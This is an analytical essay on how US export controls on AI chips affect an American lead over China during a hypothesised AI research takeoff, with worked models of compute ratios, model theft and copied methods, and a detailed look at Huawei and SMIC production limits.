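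METR saw no evidence of a major constraint in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, and its view of the possible constraints changed several times during the assessment. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed this analysis from the public version, so outsiders can't check the part most relevant to this dispute. The finding also applies to a company with a very large supply of chips, and a Chinese developer with a fraction of that supply could already be constrained.

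The report persuaded some forecasters that takeoff is near. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Thezvi puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If Lifland is right, both countries would enter takeoff mostly with chips they already have or will receive within a year, and later export control changes would come too late to affect its start.

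### A worked example

The following example shows how the slowdown factor changes a lead. The leader's takeoff lasts 12 months, and the rival starts 4 months after the leader. Each has one project, both keep their compute constant, and the rival copies nothing once takeoff begins. The lead when the rival finishes is then:

final lead = starting lag + leader's takeoff time × (N − 1)

With a compute ratio of 5 and the median exponent, N is 3.5. The rival starts 4 months late, needs 42 months and finishes 34 months after the leader. The last two columns repeat the calculation using the ends of the 80% interval.

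| Compute ratio | Rival's takeoff time (median) | Final lead (median) | Final lead if a tenfold cut slows takeoff 3.5 times | Final lead if it slows takeoff 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 months | 13 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| 5 | 42 months | 34 months | 21 months | 43 months |
| 10 | 72 months | 64 months | 34 months | 88 months |

Most of the final lead arises during takeoff. At a ratio of 5, the starting lag accounts for 4 of the 34 months. When the leader finishes, the rival has been in takeoff for 8 months but has made only as much progress as the leader made in its first 2.3 months.

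The compute ratio therefore matters much more during takeoff than in today's competition. Delivering all the chips approved by May 2026 would reduce the American compute advantage from 5.5 times to 4.7 times. Before takeoff, that reduction would shorten the lead by at most one and a half months. In this example, with each country running a single project, it would shorten the final lead by about five months, from 37 to 32. The lead would shrink more if only China pooled its compute. If a Chinese national project faced a leading American company with only 1.5 to 2 times its compute, as in *AI 2027*, the final lead would be 8 to 13 months.

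#### If the rival keeps receiving chips

A rival would gain compute during a takeoff lasting several years. If its compute grew 1.5-fold a year, its progress would speed up. China's compute would grow at roughly that rate if it added another 2.6 million H100e to its total of 5.2 million. The next table assumes that the rival's speed adjusts immediately to its new chips and that the leader still needs 12 months.

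| Compute ratio at the start of the rival's takeoff | Final lead if the rival's compute stays constant | Final lead if it grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 months | 8 months |
| 5 | 34 months | 20 months |
| 10 | 64 months | 32 months |

At larger ratios, the final lead depends heavily on chips delivered after takeoff begins. At a ratio of 10, growth of 1.5-fold a year halves the final lead. The leader's own chip purchases would matter less during its much shorter takeoff.

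By the end of its takeoff, the leader might also be able to interfere with the rival's progress or share its own technology. The final lead would be 34 months only if the leader did neither for almost three years.

#### If takeoff is faster or slower

Both the leader's takeoff time and the slowdown factor depend on how strongly compute limits research, which is disputed. If the limit is weak, the leader's takeoff might last 3 months, and a tenfold cut in compute might slow a rival by a factor of only 3.5. With five times the rival's compute, the leader would end up with a lead of about 8 months. If the limit is strong, the leader's takeoff might last 36 months, and a tenfold cut might slow a rival by a factor of 8. The final lead at the same compute ratio would be about ten years, although the rival would have plenty of time to add chips.

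A shorter lead in months can still be a larger lead in capability. During a three-month takeoff, being one month behind means trailing by a third of the progress from automated research to superintelligence. A state that cares about military advantage would want to know both measures. For a developer that wants time for safety tests, the lead in months matters more, since some tests take a fixed amount of time however fast AI improves.

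### How copying and theft shrink the lead

The worked example assumes that the rival learns from the leader until takeoff starts, and then stops. At a compute ratio of 5, this learning lets the rival start takeoff only 4 months behind. If it did all its own research, it would probably start more than a year behind. The 34-month lead is therefore what would happen if the leader suddenly became very good at keeping secrets when takeoff began.

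#### Stolen weights

If the rival steals the leader's newest model, it immediately matches the leader's capability, but it still has to finish takeoff with fewer chips than the leader. The table is based on a single theft, after which the rival progresses at its usual slower speed.

| Compute ratio | Final lead without theft | Theft 6 months into the leader's takeoff | Theft 9 months into the leader's takeoff |
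|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 5 | 34 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 64 months | 30 months | 15 months |

A theft of the model at the very end of takeoff would cut the lead to the time the rival needs to get it running. Security therefore matters more in the last months of takeoff than at the start, at least against a single theft.

These leads are somewhat too short. In the AI Futures Model, a project short of chips reaches its long-run speed only because it has developed software that is unusually efficient for its level of capability. A rival that suddenly acquires the leader's model lacks such software. At a ratio of 5, it would at first progress at a fifth of the leader's speed instead of 1/3.5. If it stayed that slow, a theft after 6 months would leave it 24 months behind instead of 15.

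A rival that steals the weights of an AI researcher also needs chips to run it. With a fifth of the leader's compute, the rival can run only about a fifth as many copies at the same speed, and fewer experiments to test their ideas.

#### Copied methods

Continuous copying of methods shrinks the lead even more than a single theft. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows 1,000-fold during its 12-month takeoff, an assumed figure, and keeps growing at that rate afterwards. Almost all of this growth comes from software. If the rival learns every new method immediately, its lag is again the time that effective compute takes to grow by the compute ratio. At a ratio of 5, that is:

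12 months × log(5) / log(1,000) = 2.8 months

The same calculation gives 1.2 months for a ratio of 2 and 4 months for a ratio of 10. If methods take time to reach the rival, that delay adds to these figures.

| Compute ratio | Rival copies nothing | Rival learns methods after 6 months | Rival learns methods immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 months | 7 months | 1 month |
| 5 | 34 months | 9 months | 3 months |
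| 10 | 64 months | 10 months | 4 months |

In this calculation, each month that the leader keeps a method secret adds a full month to its lead. Before takeoff it added only about two weeks, because half of the progress came from growing chip supplies, which secrecy didn't affect. With six months of secrecy, raising the compute ratio from 2 to 10 adds only 3 months to the lead, compared with 51 months if there is no copying.

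The calculation assumes that the rival can use every method as well as the leader can, but Epoch AI's finding about compute-dependent advances suggests that it couldn't. The rival would also have to find out about the methods, and distillation would help less if the leader kept its best models for internal use.

Whether methods would keep spreading during takeoff is uncertain. The AI Futures Project expects some leakage to continue, because outsiders can learn about a model by talking to it or reading its documentation, and because companies hire each other's researchers. But takeoff could close some of these channels, because AI systems would make most of the discoveries, the leader might publish nothing, and few human researchers would understand the newest methods well enough to take them to a competitor.

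Companies are already trying to limit what others learn. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, partly because the evidence could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the evidence risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

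Stricter secrecy would also slow the leader. AI Futures Project expects that many researchers would quit if a government moved them to an isolated base and took away their phones. In the worked example at a ratio of 5, security measures that lengthened the leader's takeoff by 2 months would still be worthwhile if they delayed the rival's access to new methods by more than 2 months. Secrecy would slow the leader less as AI took over the research, because the project would depend less on the people who might leave.

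## Do controls bring forward the day when China can make enough chips itself?

Controls on finished chips have probably sped up China's chip industry, but shortages of chipmaking machines and memory hold it back far more than a lack of customers. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The speed-up from controls will hardly matter if takeoff comes in 2028, but it could give China more compute than the controls withheld if takeoff comes in the 2030s.

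### The case that denial backfires

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that when Chinese companies can't buy American chips, they buy Huawei's, and Huawei spends the money on developing better ones. Huawei also sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. Once its data-centre chips are nearly as good as American ones, the paper argues, customers there will have a reason to buy everything from Huawei. The United States would then lose sales well beyond China and could no longer gain influence by threatening to withhold chips. Brookings recommends selling China highly capable chips, though not the best.

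Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said much the same in an April 2026 interview. He argued that American policy had already driven the US telecommunications industry out of most of the world. He said giving up the Chinese chip market would be "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, 2026). Nvidia would profit from sales to China.

American officials had similar worries when they approved H200 exports to China. They concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. Their options ranged from selling China nothing to flooding its market and overwhelming Huawei. They chose a middle course, partly to keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's CUDA software.

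Some of what the critics predicted has happened. Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*). The research firm Bernstein projects that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market will fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026 (cited in Park, *The Great Decoupling*). SMIC, the contract manufacturer that makes Huawei's chips, used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter (The Standard, *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*). *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes SMIC's AI business as a captive market created by American sanctions.

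Software has also shifted towards Huawei's chips. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for them and for CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA. It gave early access to the model to Huawei's engineers but not to Nvidia's or AMD's. Each developer that moves to Huawei's chips finds faults that Huawei can fix, which makes the move easier for the next developer.

### Would American chips slow Huawei down?

For the controls to be the cause, Chinese investment would have to fall if the United States sold more chips. Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* cites industry observers who say China's switch to domestic chips is irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in portraying the controls as futile. But Beijing has acted as if the switch were irreversible by holding back H200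 imports, which guarantees Huawei customers even without US controls.

In December 2025, CFR instead thought China was almost certainly refusing weaker Nvidia chips as a negotiating tactic to get better ones. If so, Huawei could still lose customers once Beijing got an offer it liked. That explanation is harder to defend after a year in which Beijing also kept out most of the better chips.

Huawei also has more orders than it can fill, so new orders raise the price of its chips long before they raise output. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said it had no plans for large exports of AI chips because demand at home exceeds supply, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Chinese companies raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% in two months as memory became more expensive, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ*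 (2026). SMIC waits more than 24 months for some of the equipment it orders (24-ore's *SMIC*).

Higher prices give the industry money to expand, but some of its money has little to do with controls on AI chips. CXMT, the largest Chinese maker of working memory, earned 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. Most of this came from ordinary memory for computers, servers and phones, sold during a worldwide shortage.

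The objection may get stronger when the shortage ends. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, says the industry expects the capacity shortage to last until the middle or second half of 2028. American chips sold after that could take customers from Huawei, whereas today they would mostly meet demand that Huawei can't meet. The argument about software already applies, since Chinese engineers who can get Nvidia chips have less reason to improve CANN.

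### What limits Chinese production?

#### Lithography

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. So SMIC relies on older deep ultraviolet machines and prints its finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for error.

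SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process used to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030, because both companies will improve and China probably won't have its own advanced chipmaking machines until after that.

Chinese toolmakers are making progress with older technology. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment says its dry lithography machines have helped produce more than 10 million wafers. Domestic dry machines can replace imports for simpler chips and for the less demanding layers of advanced ones. But SMIC's most advanced chips still need immersion machines, which print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer.

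#### SMIC's yields and capacity

A factory's yield is the share of its dies (the individual pieces of silicon) that work. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield is:

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

In Epoch AI's example, a 137 mm² phone chip has a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, an 800 mm² AI die would have a yield of only 12%.

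This helps explain why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, is weaker than its 2025 chip, the 910C. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm², while the 950 has two of about 400 mm². At the defect rate in the example, the smaller dies would raise yields from 18% to 35%, and each wafer would produce about three times as many working chips. Each 950 has about 60% of the 910C's speed, so a wafer of them would provide about twice as much computing power. CFR took the weaker chip as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling. The yield calculation is consistent with that, but it also shows that smaller dies were a sensible response to low yields.

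Estimates of SMIC's capacity for advanced chips vary widely. SemiAnalysis estimated 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC wants to increase its capacity fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies that it started at about 20,000.

Even 20,000 wafers a month would be more than Huawei needs for its AI chips for now. At a 35% yield, Huawei could get about 25 Ascend 950s from a wafer, so making 1.5 million a year would take roughly 5,000 wafers a month. But Huawei also needs wafers for its phones, and other companies need them too. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, count 15 companies competing for the same production lines. For companies with little influence over SMIC, the supply of wafers may well be the main limit on how many chips they can make.

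#### High-bandwidth memory

The main limit on Huawei's AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory dies that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data. The United States banned HBM sales to China in December 2024. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before the ban took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will use the stockpile to make 1.5 million AI chips that year.

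| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Only about one chip in six would use Chinese HBM, and even that estimate may be optimistic. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT had given customers samples of HBM3E, the type used in the H200, and planned limited production by the end of the year. Its yields were only 20–30%, compared with about 70% at Korea's SK hynix, and its chips performed more like the previous generation. Epoch AI also assumed some HBM would come from XMC, a smaller company whose production nobody has confirmed.

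CXMT is expanding quickly. In Epoch AI's model, the number of wafers it uses for HBM rises from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Nvidia would then have 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, though, the computing power that Nvidia pairs with each gigabyte would rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia an overall advantage in computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028.

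If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, hardly more than the 880,000 it makes in 2026 using stockpiles, smuggling and slower memory. Epoch AI also tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provide. The memory would cost over $40 billion, and Huawei would still produce only 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

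#### Performance per chip

Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, almost seven times as many as the 2 quadrillion of Huawei's Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects the gap to widen to about 17.5 times in 2027. The first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 is due in late 2028, four years after the B200.

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's for running finished models. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, and at those prices the two provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Nvidia's better software would still give it an advantage in practice. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performed about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, although its rated speed is about 80% as high, according to CFR.

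In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year (The Straits Times, *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*). A better chip gets more computing power out of scarce memory but doesn't increase the memory supply. Huawei admitted it couldn't keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

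Huawei's long-term plan is to stack layers of circuits. It hopes this will match the performance of a 1.4-nanometre chip by 2031 (Caixin Global, 2026), without the machines such a chip would normally need. But Huawei's first AI chip to use the method isn't due until 2030, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack much denser circuits in 2028. Stacking also makes the yield problem worse. At the defect rate above, if Huawei bonded 800 mm² dies without knowing which ones worked, only about 1% of pairs would have two good dies.

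#### Large clusters and cheap power

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its clusters will soon hold up to 100,000 chips, according to The Straits Times. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, all the chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't provide this across thousands of chips, so data going to distant chips shares links that may be congested.

That matters less for running models that split their work into many small pieces, each with short messages to send. Training has been harder. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site.

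A single large cluster can also use up much of a small chip supply. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but equivalent to only about 80,000 H100s.

China has plenty of electricity. Futurum reports waits of five to seven years for new grid connections in the main American AI regions, while Chinese provinces have spare capacity. Huang said in the April interview that China has fully powered data centres with nothing in them. Cheap power lets Chinese companies tolerate inefficient chips, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of chips. Even free power would save little, because electricity is only about a tenth of a B300 cluster's cost by IFP's figures.

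Power shortages that stopped American companies from installing chips would have a larger effect. AI Futures Project expects these companies to find enough power for a takeoff in 2027 or 2028, but thinks China's energy advantage would matter more in the 2030s.

### How have the production forecasts held up?

CFR's December 2025 projection has been fairly accurate. Its aggressive case, which assumed twice as many chips as its median case, projected that Huawei would produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

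| Huawei's AI chips | CFR's median case | CFR's aggressive case | Epoch AI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | No total given |

In the median case, Huawei's share is under 3% and falls to 1% by 2027. CFR assumed that Nvidia's output would grow by half each year, from 4.5 million chips in 2025 to 6.75 million in 2026 and about 10 million in 2027. It also assumed that each new Nvidia chip would make up 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second.

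Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, and Huawei will make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s. Huawei's total is 3.8% of Nvidia's, almost exactly CFR's aggressive figure, although Epoch's estimates have both companies making fewer chips than CFR assumed. These shares overstate what China can make by itself, because the 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025, contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from Korea. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its share could stay near 1% through 2028.

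More optimistic forecasts of Chinese chipmaking have been less accurate. Epoch AI's estimate of 430,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 is far below the few million that American officials thought possible. Futurum, an analyst firm, predicted in May 2026 that American controls would stop constraining Chinese AI in 2028. It put Huawei's AI chip revenue at $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, but Huawei's own forecast for 2026 averages only $3 billion a quarter, which is hard to reconcile with the steep rise Futurum described. Futurum also described CXMT as shipping the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026, but CXMT had mostly sent out samples.

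Futurum also sets a low bar for success, which is that China has chips about one generation behind those Nvidia's customers already have installed. Those chips might be enough to run AI services cheaply, but China could still have only a small fraction of American compute.

Hutcheson (2025) forecast in *Huawei announces 5nm* that Huawei would catch up with Western chipmaking by 2031 if it kept gaining three months with each generation of manufacturing technology. That may be difficult without EUV machines, because every denser generation requires more passes on the older machines.

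The years after 2028 are much harder to forecast. In an optimistic scenario where China makes 18 times as many wafers for HBM, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Nvidia's output would be about seven times as large even if it stopped growing in 2028. But Huawei's output that year would still be at least twice the 5.2 million H100e that Chinese companies have today, including rented chips. A country can therefore stop depending on foreign chips, and have enough compute for a serious AI project, long before it catches up with the leader.

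### What if takeoff comes in 2028, 2032 or 2040?

AI Futures Project argues that enforcement makes a large difference. If enforcement stays mediocre, China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict controls that also cover key equipment and components could delay Chinese independence until the late 2030s. AI Futures Project also expects a slight American lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 if enforcement is weak, and a strong lead in 2027 that lasts until 2035 or beyond if it is strict.

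The 2030 date for the lead to vanish looks early, because Epoch AI's production figures put Huawei far behind Nvidia even in the optimistic scenario. To catch up by then, China would need a great many foreign chips, a national project competing against divided American companies, or a steady supply of stolen models and methods. The broader point about timing is easier to defend, as a rough calculation shows.

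The next table compares selling China 3 million H200s a year from 2027 with selling it none. It generously assumes that withholding the chips speeds up Chinese production by a full year, though nobody has measured the effect. With this speed-up, Chinese factories make 1 million H100e a year in 2027 and 2028. By 2030 they make 5 million a year (slow growth) or 15 million (fast growth, the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range), and output then grows 1.5-fold a year. In the last column, tighter controls on equipment and memory cancel the speed-up.

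| Start of takeoff | China's gain if it can buy H200s | Gain without H200s, with the speed-up | Gain without H200s, no speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 4 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| January 2030 | 12 million | 4–6 million | 3 million |
| January 2032, slow growth | 25 million | 17 million | 10 million |
| January 2032, fast growth | 37 million | 43 million | 22 million |

The gains are counted in H100e from the start of 2027 and exclude smuggled and rented chips. A one-year speed-up adds about as many chips as the latest year's output. Withholding chips therefore starts to backfire once Chinese factories make more chips in a year than the total withheld. That happens in 2030 with fast growth and in 2034 with slow growth. A speed-up of only six months would push the fast-growth date back to around the end of 2032.

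#### Takeoff in 2028

Chip controls are most useful if takeoff is near. Suppose the United States adds 38 million H100e in 2027, as spending forecasts imply, while China adds the same 2.6 million as in 2026. The United States would then have about 8.5 times as much total compute as China. Selling China 3 million H200s that year would reduce the ratio to 6.2.

Withholding those chips would add about 14 months to the final American lead if China copied nothing once takeoff began, but only about two weeks if it kept learning American methods, even after a delay. Both figures assume one project in each country, a 12-month takeoff for the leader and the median estimate of how much a compute shortage slows a project.

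New controls on equipment would come too late to affect a takeoff this soon. SMIC will still be waiting in 2028 for some of the machines it orders now. The HBM ban was also slow to have an effect, because stockpiles kept Huawei supplied for about two years. The equipment controls that matter for 2028 are those already in place, which are a large part of why China makes so few chips today.

#### Takeoff in 2032

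By 2032, how fast Chinese production grows matters more than whether China can buy H200s. In the fast case, a one-year delay in domestic production reduces China's gain from 43 million to 22 million H100e. Even with the larger gain, China would be far behind if Nvidia kept producing at its 2028 rate of nearly 100 million H100e a year. But power shortages or cautious investors could slow American purchases by then.

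Controls on equipment and memory would therefore be more useful than controls on chips, but they still have gaps. Futurum expects the present controls to fail. It says China could remain dependent beyond 2030 if all the supplier countries banned exports of immersion lithography machines and key chemicals, but it sees no sign that they would agree to do so.

Most of the tools for bonding two layers of circuits are also outside the controls, according to Epoch AI. Besi, a leading maker of these tools, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter. But existing controls do cover some of the tools Huawei would need to raise yields and stack three or more layers.

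Equipment controls can also backfire by encouraging Chinese firms to develop their own tools. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026. But ASML's monopoly on EUV lithography suggests that replacing the machines that are hardest to build takes much longer than designing a chip.

#### Takeoff in 2040

If takeoff comes in 2040, chip sales in the 2020s will have little direct effect, because almost all of those chips will be out of service. AI Futures Project expects China to make its own advanced chips by then even under strict controls. The size of China's compute stock would depend on its factories, spending and power supply, and China might have an advantage in all three.

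Chip controls could still leave China better off than it would have been without them, if they gave its industry a lasting head start. That head start would matter less if Chinese and American factories both reached the same physical limits. Equipment controls would help the United States in 2040 only if China still couldn't make the most advanced machines of that time. A US lead based on those controls would also depend on US allies having kept such machines out of China for more than twenty years.
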